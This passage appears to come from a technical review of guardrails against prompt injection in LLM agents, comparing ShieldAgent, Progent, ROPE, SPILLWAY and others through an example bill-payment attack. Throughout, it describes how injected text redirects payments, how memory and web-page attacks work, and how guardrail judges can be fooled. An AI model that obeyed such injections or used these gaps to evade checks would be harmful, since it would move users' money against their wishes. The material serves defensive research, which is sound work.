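Both methods should prevent the extra payment in the December bill example, because the agent has no reason to make a second transfer once the software has removed or weakened the instruction. With AgentSentry, the agent can then pay the real bill. A genuine bill could still cause a false alarm if AgentSentry's probe misclassified the payment request as an attempt to control the agent, and cleaning might then remove the account number. The probe's instructions are meant to prevent this by exempting ordinary procedures and facts.

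Neither method is likely to detect a changed account number. The number isn't a command, so it stays in the text, and the agent makes the same payment every time. Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry with attacks designed to defeat it. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, only two succeeded against AgentSentry, and both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact.

### When the judge is wrong

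All these defences rely at some point on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong. Ji and colleagues describe a case from Agent Security Bench in which a user asked an agent to compare the past performance of several investment portfolios, and an injection got the agent to try to create an account. AlignmentCheck described this as "not directly aligned with the task", but allowed the call on the grounds that the agent might need an account to get the data.

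The reasoning has some basis, since some financial websites do require an account. A judge has to accept some steps whose purpose isn't obvious, or the agent couldn't do tasks that take several steps. For example, Jia and colleagues want Task Shield to allow a search through recent files when the user asks the agent to share a budget, although the search may find nothing. But an LLM can generate a possible purpose for almost any call. This is a particular problem for Task Shield because it allows any call that scores above zero.

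The judge may also read the same hostile text as the agent. Task Shield's checker receives much of the conversation, including tool results, and AgentSentry's probe has a model examine the injected text. Withholding this text would make the judge safer but less useful, because a judge that saw only the user's request and the proposed payment couldn't check whether the account number came from the bill.

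Ji and colleagues found that such errors of judgement accounted for many of the attacks that got past Task Shield and MELON. Attacks designed to exploit these errors succeeded more than twice as often against Task Shield and almost five times as often against MELON, but still only about 5 percent of the time.

Comparing two runs relies less on a model's judgement than asking a model whether a call is justified, but it detects fewer kinds of mistake. If an agent emails Bob instead of Alice when there is no injection, neither MELON nor AgentSentry would flag the email, because MELON's masked run has no instruction to follow and AgentSentry's probe has nothing to quote. Task Shield and AlignmentCheck could detect the wrong name.

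Even a careful judge often has to guess what the user would allow. A user who asks an agent to compare portfolios may not specify whether it can open accounts, and a user who asks it to "pay the bill" may not specify which accounts can receive money. A written policy can specify these permissions before the agent starts, and ShieldAgent checks an agent's actions against such rules.

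## ShieldAgent: a second agent that checks actions against written policy

Many limits on what an agent may do come from someone other than its user. A hospital decides which staff can see a diagnosis, and a company sets rules in its handbook for who can delete confidential data. A judge given only the user's request can't enforce such rules, so researchers have built guardrail agents, which are LLMs with their own tools and memory that check another agent's actions against a written policy.

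### GuardAgent

In *GuardAgent*, Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) present what they call the first guardrail agent. The developer of the protected agent writes the rules in plain language and describes the format of the agent's logs. For each check, an LLM plans how to compare the log with the rules, then turns the plan into a short program. It receives a few earlier cases from memory as examples and a set of ready-made functions to use in its programs. A Python interpreter runs the program, and the output determines whether the action goes ahead.

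Using code for the check makes the LLM less likely to alter a rule. In one test case, a nurse asked a question that required the medication and diagnosis databases, but nurses had no access to the diagnosis database. An LLM that gave its verdict directly added that database to the nurse's permissions and allowed the request. GuardAgent copied the permissions into code, compared them with the databases the question required, and refused the request.

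Xiang and colleagues built two benchmarks. EICU-AC has 316 examples in which hospital staff in three roles ask a medical agent questions. Mind2Web-SC has 200 web tasks and six rules, such as a ban on renting a car without a driving licence. With GPT-4, GuardAgent made the right decision in 98.7 percent of the hospital cases and 90 percent of the web cases, compared with 97.5 and 82.5 percent for GPT-4 without the code. The code made a larger difference to the explanations. In hospital cases that called for a refusal, GuardAgent correctly identified all the forbidden data 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for GPT-4 alone.

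Putting the rules in the protected agent's own system prompt was the worst option. The medical agent then answered only 3 percent of the permitted questions correctly.

With GPT-4, GuardAgent never refused a permitted action, but it missed a fifth of the violations in the web tasks. It did worst on a rule about films, music and video, because the LLM didn't always recognise that the rule applied to a request, a mistake that code can't correct. Xiang and colleagues also report that GuardAgent never impaired the protected agent's work with any of the four LLMs they tried. This can't be right for Llama 3.1 70B, because its precision and recall in the web tasks imply that it refused 14 of the 100 permitted actions.

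Neither benchmark contains a prompt injection. They test whether a guardrail can apply access rules to honest logs.

### From a policy document to rules

GuardAgent interprets the rules again at every check. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, do most of this work before the protected agent starts. ShieldAgent's preparation has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads policy documents, such as the EU AI Act or the handbook of the software company GitLab, and copies out every policy that restricts behaviour. It records each policy's definitions, scope and source.
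2. GPT-4o translates the policies into logical rules.
3. It rewrites rules that are inaccurate or too vague to check, and merges duplicates.
4. The software groups the rules by the action they restrict.
5. Training gives each rule a weight.

The rules use linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time ("always", "eventually", "next" and "until") to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "implies". They consist of predicates, which are statements that are either true or false at each step of the agent's work. One GitLab policy forbids users to access, change, delete or pass on confidential information without authorisation. A rule that Chen and colleagues derive from it is, in slightly simplified form:

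(confidential data AND NOT authorised user) IMPLIES NOT delete data

This is an action rule because it restricts something the agent might do. ShieldAgent also has "physical" rules, which state facts about the system. For example, GitLab classifies private data as "red data", so the predicate for private data implies the predicate for red data.

In the third step, the software can send the vaguest rules to GPT-4o first. It estimates vagueness by measuring how closely each predicate resembles others of the same type, since concrete predicates tend to be more distinctive. GPT-4o then splits compound rules and replaces predicates that nobody could observe. Rewriting one rule at a time can create duplicates and contradictions, so the software groups similar predicates and has GPT-4o merge them. The two stages alternate until nothing changes or the budget runs out. Review by human experts is optional.

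Grouping the rules saves time later. When an agent is about to delete data, ShieldAgent needs to check the action against the rules on deletion and the rules connected with them, but not against the rules on buying products.

### Checking an action

When the protected agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that action and some successful checks of similar actions from its memory. It then plans how to find the value of each predicate. It can search the run's history, ask a yes-or-no question about it, or call moderation tools that examine text, images, audio or video. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two small vision-language models for the searches and yes-or-no questions, so ShieldAgent can also use screenshots.

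In the GitLab example, ShieldAgent would have to establish whether the data is confidential and whether the user is authorised. Once every predicate has a value, it writes and runs code that checks each rule. It returns a decision, a list of the violated rules and an explanation.

### How the weights produce a decision

A violated rule does not automatically block the action. Chen and colleagues expected some extracted rules to be inaccurate and others to matter little for a particular action, so treating every rule as absolute would cause many false alarms. They use a Markov logic network, a model in which a state of affairs becomes more probable as it satisfies more rules, or more important ones:

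P(state of affairs) = (1/Z) exp(sum of θ_r over all rules r that it satisfies)

Here θ_r is the weight of rule r, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. ShieldAgent compares acting with not acting while keeping all other predicates fixed. It allows the action if

P(act) − P(not act) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the developer chooses.

Suppose an agent is about to delete confidential data for a user without authorisation. One rule, with a weight of 2.0, forbids this deletion. Another, with a weight of 0.5, says that private data counts as red data, which is true here whatever the agent does. Deleting the data satisfies only the second rule, for a total weight of 0.5, while not deleting it satisfies both, for a total of 2.5. The exponentials of these totals are about 1.65 and 12.18, which gives probabilities of 0.12 for deleting and 0.88 for not deleting. The difference is −0.76, so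 with ε = 0 ShieldAgent blocks the deletion.

The comparison can also be written as

P(act) − P(not act) = tanh((S_act − S_not) / 2)

where S is the total weight of the satisfied rules. Any rule that holds in both cases cancels out, as the rule about red data does here. Physical rules never mention the action, so they always cancel out. Chen and colleagues say that these rules protect ShieldAgent against errors in the predicates, but in the published formula they can't change the decision. They could help only if ShieldAgent used them earlier, to correct a predicate's value.

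Not acting satisfies every prohibition, so if all the applicable rules are prohibitions with positive weights, an action that breaks none of them gets a difference of exactly 0, and an action that breaks any gets a negative one. With ε = 0, ShieldAgent would block every violation, and the sizes of the weights would make no difference. With ε = −0.3, it would allow an action that broke one rule of weight 0.5 (a difference of −0.24) and still block the deletion. A positive ε would block even harmless actions unless some other rule required them. Chen and colleagues say ε sets a tolerated region, which suggests a negative value, but they don't report the value they used.

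They train the weights on actions labelled safe or unsafe, with the loss

L = max(0, −y · (P(act) − P(not act)))

where y is 1 for a safe action and −1 for an unsafe one. If the deletion's label is "unsafe", the loss is 0 because ShieldAgent already leans the right way. If the label is "safe", the loss is 0.76, and training lowers the weight of the rule against deletion. Chen and colleagues do not identify the data they used for this training, and they did not test ShieldAgent with equal weights, so nobody can tell how much the weights contribute to its accuracy.

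### ShieldAgent-Bench

To test guardrails, Chen and colleagues wrote 960 instructions for a web agent in six environments: a shopping site, a content management system, a forum based on Reddit, GitLab, a map service and the customer relations program SuiteCRM. They recorded runs in which the agent followed all the policies, then used two existing attacks to make it break at least one policy. AgentPoison puts false examples in the agent's memory, while AdvWeb changes elements of the web page. Human annotators reviewed the labels of all the runs.

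The paper's main text reports 3,110 unsafe runs, but its breakdown by environment lists 1,555 unsafe and 1,555 safe runs, so 3,110 is almost certainly the total.

Chen and colleagues compared ShieldAgent with three other guardrails, all using the same policies. The first gave GPT-4o the whole policy and asked for a verdict. The second had GPT-4o check each rule in turn and raised an alarm if it found any violation. The third was GuardAgent. In the table, accuracy and false positives are percentages, and the last two columns are averages over both attacks.

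| Guardrail | Accuracy, memory attack | Accuracy, web page attack | False positives, memory attack | False positives, web page attack | GPT-4o queries per run | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy in one prompt | 73.3 | 75.8 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Rule by rule | 82.0 | 81.6 | 18.1 | 15.0 | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 81.4 | 84.8 | 14.3 | 10.7 | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4 | 91.7 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 32.5 |

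ShieldAgent was clearly the most accurate, though the abstract makes its lead look larger than it was. According to the abstract, ShieldAgent outperforms earlier methods by 11.3 percent, with 64.7 percent fewer queries and 58.2 percent less time. All three figures match relative changes from the rule-by-rule guardrail. ShieldAgent averaged 91.05 percent accuracy and that guardrail averaged 81.8 percent, so the lead was 9.25 percentage points, or 11.3 percent of the lower figure.

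GuardAgent, the stronger competitor, had an average accuracy of 83.1 percent. ShieldAgent was about 8 points more accurate and used 27 percent fewer queries and 46 percent less time.

The 90.1 percent recall reported in the abstract is the average share of violated rules that ShieldAgent identified, not the share of unsafe runs it caught. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, the accuracy and false positive rates imply that it caught about 87 percent of the unsafe ones. ShieldAgent also shares the injection detectors' base-rate problem. If 1 run in 1,000 were unsafe, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be correct.

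The benchmark also favours ShieldAgent because Chen and colleagues aimed the attacks at policies they had already extracted from the documents. No attack targeted a policy that the extraction missed, so the scores don't measure how much of a handbook ends up in the rules.

Chen and colleagues also adapted three existing benchmarks by adding policies and recorded runs. ShieldAgent's accuracy was 91.1 percent on ST-WebAgentBench (business tasks on the web), 94.1 percent on VWA-Adv (attacks on agents that read images) and 86.9 percent on AgentHarm (requests for harmful tasks). GuardAgent scored 84, 89.9 and 78.4 percent, respectively. According to the caption to the detailed AgentHarm results, the numbers "have been slightly perturbed" by 0.1 in an alternating pattern, with no reason given. The table should report the measured values, although changes of that size don't affect the comparison.

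### Guarding an agent while it works

The tests above used recorded runs, but Chen and colleagues also attached each guardrail to a working web agent. The guardrail checked every step and sent feedback so that the agent could change course. The table shows the percentage of successfully completed tasks in which the agent followed the policy.

| Environment | No guardrail | GuardAgent | ShieldAgent |
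|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 46.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |
| Content management | 53.2 | 61.5 | 68.4 |
| Reddit | 45.9 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| GitLab | 22.8 | 36.1 | 50.7 |
| Maps | 67.9 | 74.3 | 80.5 |
| SuiteCRM | 36.0 | 40.6 | 55.9 |

ShieldAgent helped most on GitLab, where it raised compliance from 22.8 to 50.7 percent. The guarded agent still broke a policy in nearly half of the GitLab tasks it completed, which is surprising because ShieldAgent classified about nine in ten recorded runs correctly.

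The way ShieldAgent intervened may be part of the reason. If its feedback was only advice, the agent could have ignored it. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) compared several responses to a violation, using a later guardrail on Agent Security Bench. When the guardrail only told the agent about the violation and asked for a new plan, 11.9 percent of attacks still succeeded. When it blocked the tool call without an explanation, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 45 percent of its tasks. When it did both, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 63 percent of its tasks.

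The measure also has a gap, because it counts only completed tasks and Chen and colleagues do not report how many the agent completed with each guardrail. If a guardrail caused the agent to give up on the tasks where it was most likely to break a rule, compliance would rise even though the agent had become less useful. Counting all tasks would be misleading too, because an agent that achieves nothing rarely breaks a rule. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), which presents a guardrail that also updates its policies, reports that an undefended agent on ST-WebAgentBench complied with 88 to 96 percent of policies, depending on the category, but completed only 3 to 7 percent of the tasks while complying.

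### What "verifiable" covers

Chen and colleagues describe ShieldAgent's reasoning as verifiable. Given the rules and the value of every predicate, a program can determine which rules the action breaks, and anyone can repeat the calculation. An LLM that simply declares an action unsafe provides no calculation to repeat. Auditors also benefit from seeing which rule ShieldAgent applied and which handbook passage it came from.

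But the calculation depends on language models. GPT-4o selects and translates the policies, models set most of the predicates, and ShieldAgent itself writes the checking code. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of guardrails, points out that the classical theory of program monitors does not allow for predicates that "may be judged fallibly", as they often are with agents. If a model wrongly decides that a user has authorisation, valid logic will still conclude that the user may delete the data.

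The translation can also go wrong, and the prompt that Chen and colleagues give GPT-4o for this step contains an example. It says that "only authorized users can access personal data" should become:

(authorised AND has a legitimate need) IMPLIES access personal data

This rule is backwards. It means that authorised users with a legitimate need must access the data, and it places no restriction on anyone else. If an unauthorised user opened the data, the rule would still hold, so the check would find no violation. The correct rule is "access personal data IMPLIES authorised". In one of the published GitLab examples, a predicate's name in the rule also differs slightly from its name in the predicate list, so a program that matched names exactly would find no value for it.

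The refinement stage or a human reviewer might correct such errors, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many remain in the final rules. The example shows that a rule can be precise and checkable but still wrong. A developer who uses ShieldAgent should have someone who knows the policy read the rules, even though this step is optional.

The weights weaken the claim further because, with a negative ε, ShieldAgent can verify that an action breaks a rule and still allow it. That may be sensible for a minor or doubtful rule, but it means verification does not guarantee compliance.

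### Attackers who target the guardrail

AgentPoison and AdvWeb attack the protected agent. Neither is designed to mislead ShieldAgent, so its accuracy of about 91 percent is weak evidence of how well it would perform against an attacker who knows it is there.

Such an attacker could target ShieldAgent's models, which read the history of the run, including any hostile text in it, to decide whether data is confidential or a user has given permission. One wrong value can be enough to let an action through. ShieldAgent also reuses successful checks from its long-term memory, so memory poisoning could affect the guardrail as well as the agent. Separate checks of each predicate may be harder to manipulate than a single overall verdict, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

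*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Its attacker writes the user's request and tries to get a policy guard to allow a forbidden call. The guard receives the request, the proposed call, the policy, a description of the tool and the visible state of the system. Many violations depend on details, such as whether a transfer made with a permitted tool exceeds the policy's limit, so the guard can't simply learn which tools are dangerous. However, the attacker can't change the state that the guard sees, so the test leaves out indirect injection, where the hostile text is in the material the guard has to examine.

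### Independent evidence

There is little independent evidence about ShieldAgent, and the amount is easy to overestimate because another system has the same name. *AgentAuditor* (2025) reports that this other ShieldAgent, a fine-tuned judge model from the developers of the benchmark Agent-SafetyBench, did not reach the 91.5 percent accuracy they had claimed. *StepGuard* (2026) avoids the confusion by calling that model "ShieldAgent-THU".

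Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuadSentinel*, compare their guardrail with Chen and colleagues' ShieldAgent. But their accuracy and false positive rates for ShieldAgent and GuardAgent on ST-WebAgentBench are identical to the original figures, so they probably copied those figures. The comparison therefore doesn't confirm ShieldAgent's accuracy.

Their measurements of running time and token use seem to be new. On AgentHarm, ShieldAgent added 62 percent to the agent's running time and GuardAgent added 124 percent. ShieldAgent therefore added half as much time, which agrees well with the original paper. It also added 1.86 tokens for every token the agent itself used.

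Checking every action this way is slow. ShieldAgent took 31 to 34 seconds per recorded run, while StepGuard, a model trained specifically to check tool calls, needed 0.6 seconds per call on AgentDojo, or about 2.5 seconds per task. The tasks and hardware differed, so the comparison is rough, but a half-minute delay would matter in many applications.

### Successors

Later guardrails try to make the logical part stricter. Yang and colleagues object to ShieldAgent's use of probabilities and want each block to follow from a rule that the agent has demonstrably broken. QuadSentinel translates a policy such as "do not publish sensitive information" into

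NOT (sensitive information AND publishes content)

An LLM called the state tracker decides which predicates are true. To save time, it updates only the predicates that seem most relevant or that the rules for the current action require. Another component then tests the rules, and an LLM called the referee makes the final decision.

QuadSentinel's performance still depends heavily on the referee. Normally, a small model makes the first ruling, and a stronger model reviews any decision to block. On AgentHarm, this version caught 85 percent of unsafe cases and wrongly blocked 2 percent of safe ones. With a single referee and no review, it caught every unsafe case but wrongly blocked 34 percent of safe ones. Both versions used the same logic, so the low false positive rate came mainly from the stronger model's review, which also let some real violations through.

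Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls web pages, messages and tool results. They protect the guardrail by keeping its prompts fixed and removing text that looks like an instruction. They acknowledge that an attacker could still mislead the state tracker, but their experiments do not measure how often this would work.

VeriGuard uses a mathematical proof. Like GuardAgent, it has an LLM turn a plain-language rule into a program, but it does this once, before the agent starts. The LLM also writes formal conditions that the program must meet. VeriGuard asks the user about ambiguities, tests the program and passes it to Nagini, a tool that proves properties of Python code. The proof has the form

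{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that if the conditions C_pre hold before program p starts, the conditions C_post will hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the LLM revises the program and tries again.

On Agent Security Bench, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate from between 50 and 64 percent to zero for all four models that Miculicich and colleagues tested. An ordinary LLM that received the same information and judged each action directly also reduced it to zero, but VeriGuard completed 12 to 23 percentage points more tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attacks stopped succeeding before they added the proof. The benchmark results therefore provide no evidence that the proof improves security, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues have described faults in the benchmark itself.

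A proof may still prevent rare errors that a benchmark doesn't contain. But it only shows that the program meets conditions written by an LLM. At run time, another LLM reads the agent's logs and fills in the program's inputs, such as the recipients of an email. Miculicich and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on a user checking that the conditions match the user's intent.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) goes further by proving that its procedure for admitting or refusing a call correctly applies its temporal-logic rules. The proof removes a faulty checker as a source of error, but someone still has to write the right rules. *LEANGUARD* also tells the agent which rule a refused call broke, so that the agent can try again.

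Other researchers are trying to make policy checks more efficient. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) presents a benchmark for training small guardrail models. It pairs policies with written records of web agents' actions. The records leave out screenshots and page layout, and the paper attributes some of the models' errors to this omission.

### A policy for the December bill

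A policy guardrail can help with the December bill only if the payment would break one of its rules, such as a rule a company might have against paying the same bill twice. Temporal logic is well suited to such a rule because whether a payment is allowed depends on what the agent did earlier. ShieldAgent could then block a second payment towards the bill, whether it came from an injection or from the agent's own mistake.

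However, the attacker's transfer might not count as a bill payment. In that case, a general rule requiring the user's consent for transfers would be more useful, but a model would have to decide whether "pay the bill" covers an extra transfer requested in the bill.

To stop a payment to a changed account number, the company could require every payee to be on a list of approved suppliers and give ShieldAgent a tool that reads the list.

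Comparing an account number with a list doesn't require a language model, though. *MENTOR* (2026) classifies guardrails as LLM-based or rule-based and places GuardAgent among the LLM-based ones, even though it executes code. In a rule-based system, ordinary code can read the number from the tool call and block the payment, and no text in the bill can change the result.

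## Permission rules enforced outside the model

A permission rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and specifies whether to allow the call, block it or ask the user. Ordinary code evaluates the rule after the agent proposes a call and before the call runs. The same call and the same rules always produce the same decision. Companies have long controlled access to cloud services this way. Rules for agents are harder to write because every request is different and an agent often learns the right arguments only while it works.

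### Progent's policy language

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define a language for such rules. Each rule has the form

E t when { conditions }, fallback f

where E is "allow" or "forbid", t is a tool, and f is what happens in place of a blocked call. A condition can compare an argument with a fixed value, look for it in a list or match it against a text pattern. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user or return a message. By default, the message gives the reason for the block and repeats the user's task, so the agent can try something else.

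For the December bill, a person who knows which suppliers the household uses could write four rules:

- allow read_file when { file_path = "bill-december-2023.txt" }
- allow send_money when { recipient in payees and amount ≤ 500 }
- forbid send_money when { recipient in payees and amount > 500 }, fallback: ask the user
- forbid send_money when { not (recipient in payees) }, fallback: return "This account is not on the list of payees"

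Here, "payees" stands for a fixed list of account numbers. When the agent proposes a call, Progent selects the rules for that tool, checks prohibitions before permissions, and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If none holds, it blocks the call. Progent would therefore block the payments covered by the two prohibitions even without those rules, so they only determine the fallback. Unlike ShieldAgent, Progent doesn't weigh rules against each other.

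With these rules, the agent can pay the genuine bill of 98.70 if the supplier is on the list. Progent blocks the extra transfer to an attacker's account. It also blocks a single payment to a changed account number, because whoever edited the bill can't edit the list. But the conditions cover only the arguments of the current call, so the agent could still pay the same bill twice or make ten payments of 500. The agent also couldn't pay a genuine bill from a new supplier until someone added the account to the list.

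An organisation can also set general rules that apply to every task. Progent evaluates these first and uses a task's own rules only when the general ones don't decide whether to allow a call, so a task's rules can't undo a general prohibition. They can, however, allow a tool that the general rules don't mention, which Progent would block under the general rules alone. This contradicts Shi and colleagues' claim that the combined rules never allow a call that the general rules alone would block.

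### Choosing the tools before reading any data

Writing rules by hand for every request would often take longer than doing the task, so several systems have a model write them. The simplest is the tool filter from AgentDojo. Before the agent reads any outside data, an LLM picks the tools that the user's request requires, and the software removes the rest. If the user asked only for a summary of a web page, an injected request to send an email fails because the agent no longer has an email tool.

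When Ji and colleagues tested the filter with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it reduced the average attack success rate from 16 to 2 percent. It also made the agent slightly faster and cut its token use by about a third, whereas most defences slow the agent and increase its token use. But the share of tasks completed fell from 80 to 70 percent, because the model can't always predict which tools a task will need.

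The filter is also too coarse to stop many attacks, including those on the December bill, because that task requires send_money. On Agent Security Bench, where many of the attackers' tools resemble legitimate ones, about 6 percent of attacks still succeeded.

### Rules that a model writes for each task

More detailed systems have a model write conditions on the arguments as well. The table compares four of them.

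| System | What the model reads when it writes the first rules | What happens when a call falls outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Conseca | The request and other information the developer trusts | The software blocks the call and gives the agent the reason |
| Progent, automatic mode | The request and the tool descriptions | The software blocks the call, but the rules can change during the task |
| DRIFT | The request | The software allows reading, and a model judges other calls |
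| ClawGuard | The request, with the user confirming the rules | The software asks the user, unless a rule forbids the call |

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, in which a model writes the permission rules and the developer decides what that model may see. In the prototype, it sees the user's email addresses, the names of files and folders, and the date, but never the contents of emails or files. In one example, the user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, and the resulting rules allow send_email only if Alice is the sender, the recipient's address belongs to the work domain and the subject contains "urgent". They forbid delete_email altogether.

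Each Conseca rule comes with a plain-language explanation so that a person can check it. This check is needed in the email example, where the recipient must be a user on the work email list according to the explanation, but the condition accepts any address at the work domain. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts to find such mismatches.

In a test on 20 office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent completed 14 on average without rules and 12 with Conseca. It also completed about 12 under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under one that forbade all changes. The researchers then planted an email asking for messages about security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. The unprotected agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had told it to perform the tasks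 in urgent emails. The test was small and used one kind of injection, but it shows how the same action can be right for one request and wrong for another.

Progent's automatic mode also starts with a model that reads only trusted text. It then updates the rules as the agent learns more, which is risky because the new rules may depend on something an attacker wrote. A model first decides whether an update might be necessary, without seeing the tool's result. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy, P′. A solver, which is a program that reasons about logical conditions, then checks whether

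A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of all tool calls that the current policy P allows. If the new policy permits nothing that the old one blocked, it takes effect automatically. Any expansion needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, whatever it reads.

Progent's guarantee is real, but a narrower policy can still allow an attack, so the protection depends on the rules in force before the agent reads untrusted data. Suppose those rules allow payments to any account, and the agent reads a bill with an attacker's account number. A new policy that allows payments only to that account would pass the solver's check because it is narrower.

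With GPT-4o as both agent and rule writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent and on Agent Security Bench from 70.3 to 3.9 percent, with little effect on utility. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks designed to make the agent prefer one legitimate hotel to another, because Progent isn't meant to stop attacks that need no extra permission. The software approved every expansion of permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user. When the initial rules stayed fixed, 2.5 percent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, none succeeded.

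*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a plan as well as rules. Before the agent reads anything, a model lists the tools the agent should call, in order, and writes a checklist for their arguments. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist rules out using the same tool to book one from London to New York. When the agent makes a call that departs from the plan, DRIFT allows it if the tool only reads data. If the tool changes data or contacts someone outside, a model judges whether the call fits the user's intention. If it doesn't, DRIFT asks the user. Another model removes conflicting instructions from tool results.

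DRIFT reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo from 30.7 to 1.4 percent. It is less strictly rule-based than Conseca because a model, which can make mistakes, decides about unplanned payments. Allowing all reading is also risky with some tools, since an agent can leak private data in the URL of a web page it opens.

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed for agents that run commands and edit files. It derives rules from the user's request and asks the user to confirm them before the first tool call. The rules list permitted and forbidden commands, file paths and network addresses. If an item is on both lists, the prohibition applies, and if it is on neither, the software asks the user. It also asks when a command's contents seem to be hidden, for instance by encoding.

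ClawGuard stopped every attack on AgentDojo and InjecAgent with all five models that Zhao and colleagues tested, but those models already resisted at least 93 percent of attacks without it. Tests with malicious skill files and tool descriptions showed its effect more clearly. The share of attacks that failed rose from 57 to 87 percent on SkillInject, the skill file benchmark, and from 62 to 90 percent on MCPTox, the tool description benchmark. Lists of commands, paths and addresses suit a coding agent well, but they would help less with the December bill, where the dangerous value is an account number.

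### The recipient that nobody restricted

Ji and colleagues found that Progent's automatic mode failed on this task. When the user asked the agent to pay the December bill, the model wrote a good rule for read_file that restricted its arguments, but its rule for send_money allowed any arguments. Text injected into the file then determined the recipient, and the attack succeeded.

Ji and colleagues rightly blame the rules rather than Progent's design, since a stricter rule would have blocked the payment. But the model had little information on which to base a stricter rule. The request names the file but not the account, so without a list of payees, the model could only leave the recipient open, forbid the payment or require the user's approval. When Shi and colleagues tested Progent with a person reviewing its rules, they assumed that the reviewer would never allow send_money without a condition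 on the recipient, so the reviewer contributed knowledge that the automatic mode lacked.

Across all of AgentDojo, Ji and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 2.7 percent for Progent with model-written rules, slightly higher than for the tool filter. The agent completed more tasks with Progent (77 percent, compared with 70 percent with the tool filter), so the rules were less disruptive, but these results are no evidence that the conditions on arguments improved security. Shi and colleagues found a clear advantage for Progent over the tool filter in their own tests. Handwritten rules blocked every attack in Ji and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, but their writers built in a lot of prior knowledge, and the agent completed only 72 percent of its tasks.

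### Rules about where an argument comes from

A list of allowed payees works only when the payees are known in advance. Several papers from 2026 instead restrict where a value may come from. For example, a payment's recipient might have to appear in the user's request or in the bank's own records.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, start with a table of every tool that changes something and the arguments through which it could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. For each request, a model that sees only trusted information chooses which sources each of these arguments may come from. There are three:

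- the user's request and identity;
- content from a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, such as an email whose signature proves that Alice sent it;
- records that outsiders can't write to, such as the user's completed transactions.

ROPE uses code outside the model to record where each piece of text came from. Before a payment, this code checks that the complete account number appears in text from a permitted source. ROPE needs no fixed plan, so the agent can call tools in any order and discover new values as it works. Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could have written never reaches a protected argument, such as the account number. The proof assumes that the platform's authentication works and that its records are protected.

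ROPE was tested on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent often has to act on what it finds. The table shows the results, in percent, for GPT-4o-mini without an attack.

| Defence | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| ROPE | 36.7 |
| DRIFT | 18.3 |
| Progent | 6.7 |

Attacks succeeded 0.3 percent of the time with ROPE, compared with 49.6 percent for the undefended agent. Progent reduced utility very little on AgentDojo, but that benchmark may understate the utility lost to permission rules. Many of its requests contain enough information to write the rules in advance, which is often not true of requests in AgentDyn.

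For the December bill, ROPE should refuse an account number that appears only in the file. The user named the file, but that doesn't prove who wrote it. The payment can go through if the supplier's account is in the transaction records and the rule accepts those records. ROPE would still allow a payment to the wrong person if that person's account was in the records, because it checks only whether the number appears there, not whether it belongs to this bill. A first payment to a new supplier would need the account number in the request.

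Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) observe in *SPILLWAY* that tools usually return identities in separate fields, such as the sender of an email or the recipient of a past transaction, while injected instructions arrive in free text. Their system collects the values from the identity fields, so no model has to choose sources for each request. If the agent proposes a recipient that the user didn't name, the system allows it only if the value is in this collection and doesn't also appear in free text.

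That rule would block many legitimate actions, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes. SPILLWAY therefore has some fixed exceptions and a model that can reverse certain refusals. It also removes text that looks like an injection before the agent reads it, and that model can't approve a recipient that appeared in the removed text. In a test where the user asked the agent to pay a bill, the model approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the removal step was missing.

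AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against SPILLWAY in tests with three agent models and four environments. But part of this result comes from recognising the benchmark, because one of SPILLWAY's rules for removing text looks for the tags that the attack puts around its instructions. SPILLWAY took less than half a second per task, while MELON, Progent and DRIFT took up to 23 seconds. Lim and colleagues also report that ROPE let attacks through in three of seven environments where SPILLWAY let none through. As with AttriGuard and AgentSentry, this comparison comes from the developers of a competing method.

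An account number written in the December bill is free text, so SPILLWAY's first check would refuse it, genuine or false, and the model would then decide. SPILLWAY removes statements that a payee's account has changed, which are common in invoice fraud. But if a false number simply replaced the real one, there would be no such statement to remove, and the model would have no better basis for a decision than the agent had.

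*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces FactAuthBench, a benchmark for parameter hijacking, which the paper calls parameter poisoning. The benchmark extends AgentDojo with 144 cases, each with a clean and an attacked version. An attack succeeds if the attacker's value appears in a tool call that the software executes.

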